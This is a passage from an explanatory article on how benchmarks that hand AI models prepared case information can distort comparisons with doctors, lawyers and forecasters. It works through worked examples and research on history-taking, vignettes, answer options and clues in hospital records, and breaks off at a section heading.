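# How information supplied in benchmarks can inflate comparisons of AI with human experts

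## What do doctors, lawyers and forecasters do before a case is ready to judge?

Researchers often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with human experts by giving both the same written case and scoring their answers. In medicine the case is usually a summary of a patient, in law a statement of facts, and in forecasting a question about a future event, sometimes with news articles and a market's current odds. At work, experts put much of this material together themselves. A test that supplies it leaves out part of the job, which may make the AI look better against the experts than it would on the whole job. But the AI may gain no advantage, since the test spares the human participants the same work.

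A patient tells her doctor, "I feel tired." A medical test question might describe the same patient as a 46-year-old woman who has had four months of worsening fatigue, with constipation, dry skin and a weight gain of five kilograms. It would add that her pulse is 54 and her thyroid-stimulating hormone level is 38, where normal is below about 4, and then ask for the diagnosis. Most medical students could answer that question (she has an underactive thyroid). To get from her complaint to that description, a doctor has to talk to her, examine her, order a blood test and, most importantly, decide that the thyroid is worth testing out of the dozens of things that make people tired.

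That work is information gathering, which means finding the facts needed for a judgement by asking questions, examining, ordering tests, and searching for or requesting documents, and deciding when to stop. Supplied information is whatever a study gives its participants, human or AI, at the start. The thyroid paragraph is a curated vignette, a short written case whose relevant facts someone has already chosen and arranged.

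The AI systems in these comparisons are mostly language models, programs that developers train on huge amounts of text to answer questions and write in ordinary language. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers give many systems the same test. The human baseline is the people whose scores are compared with the model's, together with the time, reference books and information they had. A claim of parity means that the AI performs as well as those people on a stated measure. If the measure is naming the disease in the thyroid paragraph, the claim covers only the last step of diagnosis.

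### The doctor's search

Much of what psychologists know about how doctors gather information goes back to research that Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka published in 1978. Doctors' questions are hard to study without someone to answer them, and Barrows and Tamblyn (1980) recall that Elstein and Shulman wanted actors trained to play patients consistently for the research.

*Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002) reviews this work and what followed. On a difficult case, the doctor forms a few hypotheses early, works out what else should be present if each were true, and looks for those findings. Experienced physicians do this faster than novices and start from better hypotheses, while some novices keep collecting data and struggle to move on to considering what it might mean. On easy cases, experts mostly recognise a pattern without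 explicitly testing hypotheses.

The tired patient might have anaemia, an underactive thyroid, depression or a new baby. "Do you feel the cold more than you used to?" is a good question because the answer is likely to differ between those possibilities. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, makes this exact:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

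The likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if the patient has the disease, divided by its probability if the patient does not. Suppose the doctor starts with a 10% chance of thyroid disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. A finding three times as common in people with the disease raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. A finding equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Elstein and Schwarz think that only a minority of clinicians reason with Bayes' theorem in daily practice, but it shows why some questions are more informative than others.

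They also point out that a clinician can collect data thoroughly but misread it, or collect too little but interpret it correctly. A vignette can reveal the first error but not the second, because it supplies data that someone else has already collected.

Doctors must also decide when to stop gathering information. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) models diagnosis as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each moment, the patient has a true condition that nobody sees directly. The doctor uses partial observations, such as answers, vital signs and test results, to assign a probability to each possible condition, then chooses whether to gather more information, treat, or stop and diagnose. Gathering more information takes time and money. A patient with bleeding between the skull and the brain probably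 needs surgery fast, so it would be unwise to wait half an hour for an ultrasound of the heart.

In this model's terms, a curated vignette provides all the observations at once, at no cost, and leaves one action to choose. Meincke and colleagues classify almost all existing medical studies of AI as "one-shot" in this sense.

### The lawyer's facts and the forecaster's evidence

Suppose a warehouse worker tells an employment lawyer that the company fired her for complaining about safety. The lawyer needs to find out when she complained, to whom, and whether it was in writing. The lawyer also needs to know who decided to dismiss her and whether that person knew about the complaint. The client can answer some of these questions, though she may misremember or leave out the embarrassing parts. Other answers are in emails and personnel files that the employer holds, and the lawyer has to request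 them, formally if the case goes to court.

The law determines which facts matter. A dismissal two days after the complaint helps the client, unless managers had already planned it a month before the complaint. But the lawyer can't be sure which law applies until she has some of the facts, so she goes back and forth between law and facts, much as the doctor does between hypotheses and findings. Along the way she learns what the other side disputes. A law exam gives the relevant facts in a paragraph or two, and nobody disputes them.

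Forecasters work mostly from public sources, which are far more numerous than anyone can read, and have no patient or client to question. To answer "Will the central bank cut interest rates by June?", a careful forecaster first reads the terms to check, for example, whether a cut announced in June but effective in July counts. The forecaster then looks for a base rate, which is how often such events happen in comparable circumstances. If the bank has cut at 5 of its last 20 meetings, the starting estimate for one meeting is 25%. If two meetings remain before June and are treated as independent, the chance of at least one cut is 1 − 0.75², or about 44%.

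The forecaster then has to follow inflation figures, speeches by the bank's governors and reports of disagreement among them, any of which may raise or lower the forecast. This continues for weeks while the question is open, because a forecast that was sensible in March can be unreasonable by May. A study that supplies selected articles with the question spares the forecaster this search. If it also supplies a market price, it provides the result of other people's searching and judgment.

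### How much of a diagnosis comes from the history?

Of the three fields, only medicine has a long record of attempts to measure what each stage of gathering information contributes. Doctors divide the material into the history (what the patient tells them, largely in reply to questions), the physical examination, and investigations such as blood tests and scans. Medical teachers often say that 80% of diagnoses come from the history alone. *A History of Patient History-Taking* (Zander, 2022) traces the idea to the physician Robert Platt, who in 1947 wrote down his diagnosis for 100 patients after each stage. His diagnosis after the history matched the final one in 68 patients and was substantially correct in another six.

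Hampton, Harrison and colleagues ran a more careful version in an outpatient clinic, reported in *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (1975). Physicians read the family doctor's referral letter, took the history, and then listed up to three possible diagnoses, dividing ten points of confidence among them. They did this again after the examination. Two months later the researchers compared these entries with the diagnosis in the patient's records. For 66 of 80 new patients, the physician's diagnosis after the letter and history matched the records. The examination was useful in seven more cases and laboratory investigations in another seven.

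The patients came with a referral letter from their family doctor. The final diagnosis was the same as the family doctor's for 37 of the 80 patients, so for nearly half of them a doctor had already gathered information and made a judgment before the clinic physician asked anything. For four of the 37, neither doctor reached a firm diagnosis. The clinic physicians also differed a good deal in how much information they gathered, with the average number of investigations per patient ranging from 4.6 for one doctor to 10.0 for another.

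Zander collected six studies of this kind, including Gerald Sandler's from 1980, which was by far the largest, and Roshan and Rao's from India, *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000).

| Study | Patients | Diagnosed from the history |
|---|---|---|
| Platt, 1947 | 100 | 74% |
| Hampton and colleagues, 1975 (history and referral letter) | 80 | 82.5% |
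| Sandler, 1980 | 630 | 56% |
| Salt Lake City clinic, 1992 | 80 | 76% |
| Roshan and Rao, 2000 | 98 | 79% |
| Los Angeles neuro-ophthalmology clinic | 115 | 88% |

Zander's figure of 75.9% is a plain average of the six percentages, so Platt's 100 patients count as much as Sandler's 630. Weighting each study by its number of patients lowers it to about 66%, which gives the saying weaker support. The studies also measured slightly different things, and only one of them is large, so both figures are rough.

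How much the history contributes to a diagnosis depends heavily on the setting. Hampton and colleagues warned against extending their result beyond non-urgent patients referred by a family doctor, and noted that physical signs may be decisive in emergencies. Paley, Zornitzki and Cohen (2011), in *Utility of clinical examination in the diagnosis of emergency department patients*, studied 442 adults admitted to an Israeli hospital from its emergency department. According to the trade publication *AIM*, from HealthExec, the doctors named the history alone as the key to the diagnosis in only about 20% of cases, the history with the examination in about another 40%, and the history with basic tests, with or without an examination, in 33%. The gap between that 20% and Hampton's 66 out of 80 is wide, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because these doctors had all the material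 in front of them when they judged what had helped.

Doctors can think of the right diagnosis before they have enough evidence to act on it. Roshan and Rao asked doctors to rate their confidence in the correct diagnosis out of ten, and it rose from 6.4 after the history to 7.6 after the examination and 9.8 after the investigations. In 119 primary care visits, *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) traced 78% of correct hypotheses to the patient's opening complaint and a further 16% to the rest of the history. Examination and quick laboratory tests added few correct hypotheses and did more to rule out wrong ones.

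In all of these studies, a doctor took the history. The percentages therefore measure how often a diagnosis can be reached from information that a trained person has just gathered from the patient, with the freedom to follow up on anything that sounded odd. Zander adds that a history also includes the patient's tone and general appearance, which a typed summary mostly loses.

*Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* (Fukuzawa, 2024) tested how often ChatGPT, using the June 2023 version of GPT-4, could diagnose a case from the patient's history alone. The cases came from a set of 45 short vignettes that the medical journal *The BMJ* published in 2015 for testing online symptom checkers. Fukuzawa kept the 30 that had a single clear diagnosis and included examination or test findings. ChatGPT received each case twice, in separate chats, once with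 only the history and once with all the findings as well. Each prompt ended by asking for the most likely diagnosis, and three physicians judged whether the answers matched the correct one. ChatGPT was right in 23 of 30 cases (76.6%) with the history alone and in 28 of 30 (93.3%) with all the findings.

The first figure is very close to Zander's 75.9%, and Fukuzawa notes the resemblance to earlier results with physicians. The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because a score of 23 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 59% to 88%. The cases were also fairly simple, and instead of taking a history, ChatGPT read one from which the vignette's writer had already removed most of the irrelevant details.

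The author sometimes removed too much from the cases. The history for the appendicitis case, which ChatGPT misdiagnosed as gastroenteritis, did not mention whether the pain had moved, a classic clue. The ear infection case listed no ear symptoms, and the meningitis case listed only headache and fever. A doctor would have asked these patients about the missing details. The test gave ChatGPT no chance to ask, so it is unknown whether it would have. A prepared case can therefore lower a model's score as well as raise it.

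### Why tests use prepared cases

Researchers have good reasons to use vignettes. Nendaz and colleagues, writing about the training of doctors, call them more practical and time-efficient than having learners start from the complaint and ask for the rest, but note that they skip the step where the clinician decides what further information to get. Vignettes save even more time and effort in testing AI, because a model can read hundreds of them in an afternoon without patients having to repeat their stories. Each case also has a known answer to grade against.

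A written case also gives everyone the same information. Two doctors who interview the same patient will hear different things, so if one gets the diagnosis wrong, the fault might lie in the interview or in the reasoning. Researchers who want to study reasoning alone have good reason to hold the interview fixed. They can also reuse the same cases years later. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave a newer model six unpublished vignettes that an earlier team had already given to GPT-4 and 50 general physicians. Testing an AI on real patients during their care would be slower, and Meincke and colleagues note that it raises serious ethical difficulties.

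Brodeur and colleagues trace the use of difficult written cases as the standard test for medical computing to a 1959 *Science* paper by Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted on reasoning in medical diagnosis. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) credits the two with bringing logic, probability and value theory into medical decisions, but does not mention test cases. The best-known source of cases is the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are difficult teaching cases with a confirmed diagnosis. They date from 1923, according to *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), and developers of diagnostic programs have tested their systems on them for decades.

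Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that such cases, including several of their own, depend on clinicians who "clean up" the record first, and that scores on them may overstate how well a model would do with the messy data in a working hospital. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, also criticize packaged vignettes, which can hide a model's tendency to settle on a diagnosis too early or order tests indiscriminately. Ledley and Lusted recognized part of the problem in November 1959, when they wrote in the abstract of *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis* that much work remained in trying their methods "under practical conditions."

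## When does supplying the information inflate a comparison?

A prepared case makes an AI look better against experts only if having to gather the information would reduce the AI's accuracy more than the experts'. To check this, a study would have to measure the accuracy of the AI and the experts both when the information is supplied and when they have to gather it themselves.

Let S(g, d) be the accuracy of judge d, meaning the share of cases d gets right, when d works from information that g gathered. A is the AI, H is the human expert, and c is a curated case, for which the case's writer gathered the information. So S(c, A) is the AI's score on vignettes, and S(A, A) is its score when it asks its own questions and orders its own tests. S(c, H) and S(H, H) are the same scores for the expert.

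A vignette study reports this difference:

claimed gap = S(c, A) − S(c, H)

On the whole job, the difference would be:

end-to-end gap = S(A, A) − S(H, H)

Inflation is the amount by which the claimed gap exceeds the end-to-end gap. Subtracting one from the other and grouping each side's scores together gives:

inflation = [S(c, A) − S(A, A)] − [S(c, H) − S(H, H)]

Inflation is the points the AI loses when it has to gather the information itself, minus the points the expert loses when doing the same. If both lose 20 points, the vignette scores are too high for both, but the comparison is still right. If the expert loses more, inflation is negative, and the AI is further ahead (or less far behind) than the vignettes suggested.

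In *Hx2Dx*, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) call the AI's loss the "gathering loss" and put it at 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points for seven models. They report no scores for physicians, so their results cover only the AI's half of the formula.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose every case has one decisive finding, such as the thyroid blood test for the tired patient. A judge who obtains it makes the right diagnosis with probability p1. A judge who doesn't has to rely on everything else, and is right with probability p0. If q is the chance of obtaining the finding, then:

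accuracy = q × p1 + (1 − q) × p0

A vignette always includes the finding, so q is 1 and accuracy equals p1. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time with the finding and 30% without it, while the expert is right 75% of the time with it and 35% without it. The AI then leads by 15 percentage points on vignettes.

Now suppose the AI and the expert each have to gather the information themselves. The AI tends to stop asking questions too early and obtains the finding in 60% of cases, while the expert obtains it in 90%.

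AI: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.66

Expert: 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.71

The AI's 15-point lead has become a 5-point deficit. The AI lost 24 points when it had to gather the finding itself and the expert lost 4, so the vignettes inflated the AI's lead by 20 points. The result depends on the values of q. If the AI obtains the finding in 80% of cases and the expert, perhaps short of time, in only 50%, the AI's lead grows to 23 points, so the vignettes understated it by 8.

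| Invented scenario | AI | Expert | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette, finding supplied | 0.90 | 0.75 | 15 |
| Both gather; AI obtains the finding in 60% of cases, expert in 90% | 0.66 | 0.71 | −5 |
| Both gather; AI obtains the finding in 80% of cases, expert in 50% | 0.78 | 0.55 | 23 |

In this model, having to gather the finding lowers accuracy by (1 − q) × (p1 − p0), the chance of missing the finding multiplied by how much accuracy it adds. An AI can therefore gather as well as the expert and still lose more accuracy. If both obtained the finding in 80% of cases, the AI's lead would shrink from 15 points to 11, because the finding adds 60 points to this AI's accuracy and only 40 to the expert's. An AI that judges better than the expert can also gather less well and still match the expert overall. If the expert obtains the finding in 90% of cases, this AI needs it in only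 about 68% to draw level.

One party can gather the information and another can judge it. If the AI in the first gathering scenario read what the expert had gathered, its score, S(H, A), would be 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.84, which is better than either managed alone. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), primary care doctors and AMIE, Google's conversational system for diagnosis, interviewed the same patient actors by text chat. AMIE's diagnoses were about as accurate from the doctors' interviews as from its own, and in both cases they were more accurate than the doctors' diagnoses. This suggests that AMIE's lead came from judgement, though another language model did the grading for this part of the study.

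In real cases, q depends partly on the same skill that p1 and p0 are supposed to measure, because a doctor who doesn't suspect the thyroid won't order the thyroid test. Having to gather information can even help when the vignette leaves out a useful clue, as Fukuzawa's appendicitis case did.

Inflation is also hard to estimate precisely because it combines four scores, each with its own sampling error. If each score came from 100 separate cases, the 20 points of inflation in the example would have a 95% margin of error of about 16 points, and the 8-point understatement could easily be due to chance.

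### Experts lose accuracy too

Models often do much worse when they have to gather the information themselves. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) reports that its best model's accuracy fell from 69% on complete cases to 35% when it had to gather the information. This is good evidence that the 69% was a poor guide to how the model would run a consultation. It doesn't yet show that earlier claims of parity with doctors were inflated, because doctors weren't tested under the same two conditions. A model can lose accuracy by gathering information and still be ahead of doctors. When AMIE and primary care physicians each held video consultations with patient actors, AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 91% of cases and the physicians' in 77%, according to *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time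 Video Consultations* (2026).

Doctors diagnose less accurately when they have to ask for the information themselves. *Teaching Diagnostic Skills* (Nendaz, Raetzo and colleagues, 2000) tested 155 medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and general internists on two cases from real patient files. Some read a full vignette. Others got a one-sentence complaint, such as that a 26-year-old man was coughing up blood, and wrote down requests for information one at a time, which an investigator answered from the patient's chart. All 21 internists who read a vignette made the right diagnosis, compared with 23 of the 39 (59%) who started from the complaint. Among residents, 81% were right with the vignette and 47% with only the complaint to start from. The figures for students were 36% and 10%.

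For the man coughing up blood, the participants who had to ask for information collected 19 findings on average, more than the 12 in the vignette. But they found fewer than 7 of those 12, and those who missed the diagnosis had collected fewer of the findings that the researchers judged critical. Gruppen, Wolf and Billi (1991) reached a similar conclusion from two experiments in *Information Gathering and Integration as Sources of Error in Diagnostic Decision Making*. Physicians often failed to pick the most useful information, but their diagnoses mostly agreed with those given by formal probability rules for the same data.

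The internists' 41-point fall is probably larger than it would be at work. Nendaz and colleagues used only two cases, with different people in each format, and counted a missing final diagnosis as wrong. Some internists found that the man had widespread lung disease and "admitted" him to hospital without pursuing the diagnosis, which is reasonable for a generalist. The internists also couldn't see or hear the patient.

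The formula works for any two groups, including the internists and the students. The internists led by 64 points on vignettes and by 49 when both groups had to gather information, so the formula implies that the vignettes inflated their lead by about 15 points. Ratios give the opposite impression. The internists were right 2.75 times as often as the students on vignettes, and almost six times as often when gathering information. The students could lose at most 36 points, because that was their score on vignettes. A study should therefore report all four scores and not only the gaps, especially when one group is much weaker than the other.

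The human half of the formula is missing outside medicine as well. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. Other professionals chose the better piece of work without being told who had produced it. The prompts gave the full context of each task, though the researchers, who work at OpenAI, acknowledge that working out the context often takes effort in real life. They also tried prompts that were, on average, 42% as long and left out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, but they report no test of professionals with the shorter prompts. A new employee given a vague brief would probably do worse too, but an experienced one might guess what the boss meant or ask.

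### When only one side has the information

The formula assumes that the AI and the expert read the same case, c, and that each would normally work with the resources the study allowed. Many comparisons break one of these assumptions.

A study may give the AI information that the human baseline never saw. For example, a forecasting model's prompt might include the current market price, while the people it is compared with forecast without seeing it. If c+ is the case with this extra information, the study reports S(c+, A) − S(c, H). This exceeds the claimed gap on equal information by the AI's gain from the extra information, S(c+, A) − S(c, A). The humans have no matching gain to subtract, so the error favours the AI if the information helps it.

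The imbalance can also hurt the AI. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, AMIE interviewed patients before their appointments at a primary care clinic, and the researchers compared the diagnoses it suggested with the final diagnosis. For some patients, the doctor reached the final diagnosis only after further tests and visits. The researchers were therefore scoring AMIE partly against information nobody had at the time of the interview.

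Researchers may also take away something that experts normally use. Nori and colleagues gave physicians and models the same short summary of each case, and both had to get the rest from a gatekeeper, a program that holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. But they told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because the cases come from a medical journal and are available online, so a search might have turned up the answer, and because some search engines add AI-written summaries. They also wanted to measure what the physicians could do on their own.

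As Nori and colleagues acknowledge, doctors at work look things up, ask colleagues and refer difficult patients to specialists. Taking these resources away lowers S(H, H), so it can exaggerate the AI's lead even when both sides gather all their own information. All 21 physicians in the study worked under this restriction, so its results don't show how large the effect was.

It is not obvious what conditions would be fair. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and external tools as the AI. Matching conditions can change a result. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) found that a previously reported difference in object recognition disappeared when they made the conditions more equal. But the same restriction can hurt one side more than the other.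 A physician who looks up rare diseases probably loses more without a search engine than a model that learned from a large amount of medical text.

If the question is whether an AI matches doctors at work, the doctors should have what they have at work, even if the model is tested under different conditions. The study also has to report the conditions for both. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state how much time and what resources the human participants had, and any important differences between the human and AI tests.

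### When judgement given the facts is the right question

A vignette study measures how well someone interprets information they are given, but the whole task also includes gathering it.

Shimkhada, Solon and colleagues (2016), in *Misdiagnosis of obstetrical cases and the clinical and cost consequences to patients*, call the two kinds of error that Elstein and Schwarz described exploratory errors (in gathering information) and synthesis errors (in interpreting it). In practice the two overlap. Shimkhada and colleagues' example of a synthesis error is not ordering a blood test for a patient who looks pale, which would be a failure of gathering in the S(g, d) notation. The doctor misjudges what the pallor means, and so never gets the result that might have corrected the mistake.

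Sometimes people want the AI only to judge the facts it is given. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024, an earlier version of their 2026 paper) compared second opinions from OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) on 79 emergency cases at a Boston hospital. The model and the physicians gave their opinions at triage, at the emergency doctor's evaluation and at admission, each time using information that the hospital's staff had already collected.

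A second opinion from the record works this way. If a hospital wants to know whether an AI or another doctor would interpret its records better, it should compare their scores on the same records, and it doesn't need to correct for any loss from gathering information. The records need to be as the hospital has them, with their gaps and clutter, so it matters that Brodeur and colleagues used unedited clinical data. They still call the task a proof of concept, because emergency doctors are often less concerned with the exact diagnosis than with how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately.

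But when an AI interviews patients before any doctor has seen them, its own questions determine what evidence will be available, as Ravenda and colleagues point out. A high score on complete cases is weak evidence that it would ask the right questions.

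## What does a written-up case already give away?

Almost everything in the vignette of the tired woman points to the thyroid. A real patient might also bring up a sore knee, a new job and a sister with diabetes, and her doctor would have to work out which of these mattered. The vignette's writer knew the diagnosis and did that sorting in advance.

Case writers also decide which test results to report, what the reader has to produce and, in multiple-choice exams, which answers to offer. Researchers can undo these decisions one at a time and measure how far a model's score falls, but how much each decision inflated the comparison also depends on how far the experts' scores fall.

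### Which facts matter

Some of the most useful sentences in a written-up case describe what a doctor looked for and did not find. Patients don't volunteer that they have no swollen lymph nodes. If a case mentions that there were none, someone thought to check, perhaps because they were considering lymphoma, and the reader gets both the idea of checking and the result.

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* tests how much the normal findings in a written-up case help models diagnose it. Its benchmark, CPC-Bench, has 47,648 questions drawn from 7,102 clinicopathological conferences. Physicians labelled the findings in a sample of cases as abnormal or explicitly normal, and the researchers used these labels to develop an automatic method for the rest. They then deleted the normal findings from 377 recent cases and had models diagnose the patients again. The models'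 first-choice accuracy fell by about 2–3% on average.

This effect is small. The abnormal findings stayed in, and most of the help seems to come from them. In another task, the researchers revealed each case one event at a time. After the first event, OpenAI's o3 included the right diagnosis in its list in 27% of cases, and by the fifth its accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points. GPT-4o, an older model, gained only 15 points from the same text.

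The paper gives no physicians' scores on either task. Physicians' scores might drop even less than the models' when the normal findings are removed, since physicians can assume that anything the writer left out was normal. But even if their scores didn't drop, the normal findings would have inflated the models' standing relative to physicians by only the 2–3% that the models lost.

Deleting facts from a vignette doesn't make it as cluttered as a real history, so other researchers have added irrelevant ones. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) describes MedDistractQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam with irrelevant statements inserted. Some use a medical word in an everyday sense (a swimmer's "stroke" would be an example), and others refer to an unrelated health condition. These statements lowered models' accuracy by up to 17.9%. Neither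 further training on medical text nor letting models retrieve reference material solved the problem, and in some cases these measures made the results worse.

The 17.9% fall is the largest, and other results are milder. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025) reports a similar experiment with board-style questions for neurosurgeons. Every model lost accuracy, but the proprietary ones held up better, losing between 1.4% and 6.7%.

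All these figures are for models. Doctors can miss important details too, as in the experiment with the man coughing up blood, but few would suspect a brain haemorrhage because a patient mentioned her swimming stroke. Such distractions probably hurt models more than doctors, so clean vignettes somewhat inflate the models' performance relative to doctors'. For the proprietary models in the neurosurgery experiment, the inflation can't exceed their largest loss, 6.7%, unless irrelevant detail improves doctors' performance. Giving doctors the same padded questions would show how large the inflation is.

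### Tests that somebody thought to order

The tired woman's thyroid result is informative, but so is the fact that someone suspected her thyroid enough to test it. A reader who would never have thought of the thyroid can pick up that suspicion from the case, even before looking at the result.

Hospital records contain many such clues, and Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018, *Biases in electronic health record data*) measured how informative they are. Using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals, they tried to predict from one type of laboratory test at a time which patients would be alive three years later. For 233 of 272 types of test, merely having had the test was associated with survival. Having had a test was usually associated with dying sooner, but patients who had cholesterol tests and others typical of a routine check-up tended to do better than average.

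For example, when doctors ordered a white blood cell count at 4 am and the result was normal, 85.4% of patients were alive three years later. When they ordered it at 4 pm and the result was abnormal, more patients survived, 93.0% of those with a low count and 91.4% of those with a high one. Doctors don't generally order blood tests at 4 am unless they are worried about a patient. They also tend to repeat a test quickly when they are worried, and only 78.9% of patients survived when a normal count came less than a day after their previous one.

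Agniel and colleagues then compared predictions from the test results with predictions from when the tests were ordered (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the last test). For 174 types of test, results, timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted better than results for 118 of them (68%).

This is strong evidence that doctors' orders reveal what they think, but it concerns survival rather than diagnosis, and vignettes seldom give the hour of a blood test. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, went further and removed the results. They trained neural networks on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only patient demographics, some facts about the hospital and the admission, and the items billed on the first day. A bill lists what the staff did but not what they found. Even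 so, anyone with medical training could guess what the doctors suspected from one sample bill for a patient with a heart attack, which includes an electrocardiogram, two tests for troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle), aspirin and heparin.

The researchers scored predictions by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The networks, which used bills, reached 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. The published models they were compared with used the full record, including notes and results, and scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77.

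The comparison is rough, because the published models came from two hospitals and the billing models from 973. Demographic and hospital details alone also accounted for most of the predictive power, so the doctors' actions explain only part of it. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues nonetheless warn that a model can score well by "looking over" clinicians' shoulders. When a test for a dangerous condition comes back normal, the doctor who ordered it stops suspecting the condition, but the model may still rate the patient as high risk because the test was ordered.

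Even the length of a record is a clue to how ill the patient is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that those in the fourth class of the anaesthetists' scale of illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the first, healthiest class. These traces are hard to remove. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* fills in estimated values for blood tests that doctors hadn't ordered, but acknowledges that the pattern of testing still partly reaches its model.

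A language model reading one case may not have learned from millions of billing records that a 4 am blood count is a bad sign, but it knows as well as any doctor why people order troponin. The emergency records in Brodeur and colleagues' comparison of o1 with two attending physicians contain such clues to what the treating clinicians suspected, and the physicians in the study could use them too. Doctors read each other's notes every day, and there is no obvious reason why a colleague's suspicions should help them less than they help a model. This is a guess, though, because neither Agniel and colleagues nor Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested physicians.

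Most of the normal findings in a written-up case are there only because a doctor went looking for them, so they hint at what the doctor suspected. In CPC-Bench, deleting them removed some of these hints and lowered the models' scores by 2–3%. Abnormal results also hint at the doctor's suspicions, but deleting them would delete evidence too. One way around this is to have a gatekeeper release results only when the model asks for them. The problem matters most where an AI would see patients before any doctor had, because it would then lack the hints it had in the test.

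### A list of possible answers

A multiple-choice question about the tired woman might end with four diseases, one of them an underactive thyroid. A reader who hadn't thought of the thyroid can now consider it and check all four diseases against the findings, whereas a doctor seeing a patient isn't given a list of options. Medical schools favour the format for its efficiency, coverage and reliability (Potter and Mclachlan, 2025, *Assessing medical knowledge*).

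Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, measured how much answer options help twelve current models from six developers. They left PubMedQA, one of their four medical benchmarks, out of this comparison because its answers are always yes, no or maybe, so hiding them changes little. The other three supplied 2,576 questions from US licensing exams, Indian entrance exams and a set of practice cases. Each model answered every question twice, once with four options to choose from and once without them, writing its own answer. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them.

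| Model | With options | Without options | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 |
| Average of all twelve | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 |

The answer options also affect which model scores higher. MedGemma 27B, which Google specialised for medicine, beats Mistral Large 3 with the options and trails it by almost 9 points without them.

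Some of the 31-point loss has nothing to do with medicine. A model that knows the answer to 50.9% of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest would score about 63%, so lucky guesses could account for 12 of the 31 points. Some questions also make little sense without their options, such as one that asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth. A language model graded the written answers against the exam's key. A veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its grades agreed with 49, so the grading seems reliable, but a reasonable answer that differed from the key still counted as wrong.

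The rest is probably help from the answer options, which is considerable. When Nananukul and Kejriwal gave models only the four options and asked them to write the question, the strongest models produced a match for the hidden original about a quarter of the time. These matches seem to come more from inference than from memory of the published exams. The researchers had another AI model check 120 of them in two independent runs, and both runs rated 107 as something a reader could infer from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. Neither run found a match that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original.

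When given the answer options, the study's human experts scored 87% on the US licensing questions and the best models scored 94.7%. Without the options, the best model scored 76.5%, but the study has no score for the experts under that condition.

In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) tested both models and people with and without answer options, using a benchmark that pairs each multiple-choice question with a free-response version. Without the options, three models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B) scored 39.4 points lower on average, and humans scored 22.3 points lower. By the formula for inflation, the options raised the models' standing relative to humans by about 17 points. Even with the entire question hidden and only the options shown, the models scored 6.7 points above chance.

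Printed options did favor those models, but it is less clear that they favor the best current ones. Without options, GPT-5.6 Luna lost only 18 points on the US licensing questions, less than the 22 points people lost on the questions in Singh and colleagues' study. If Nananukul and Kejriwal's experts also lost 22 points, they would fall to about 65%, and the model's lead would grow from 8 points to nearly 12. That calculation is weak evidence because it borrows the human loss from different questions and different people, but it shows how easily printed options could understate a model's lead instead of inflating it. *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval* (2024) also found that every model did worse without options, but that the loss for DeepSeek-R1, the best of the larger models, was modest.

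### What has to be produced

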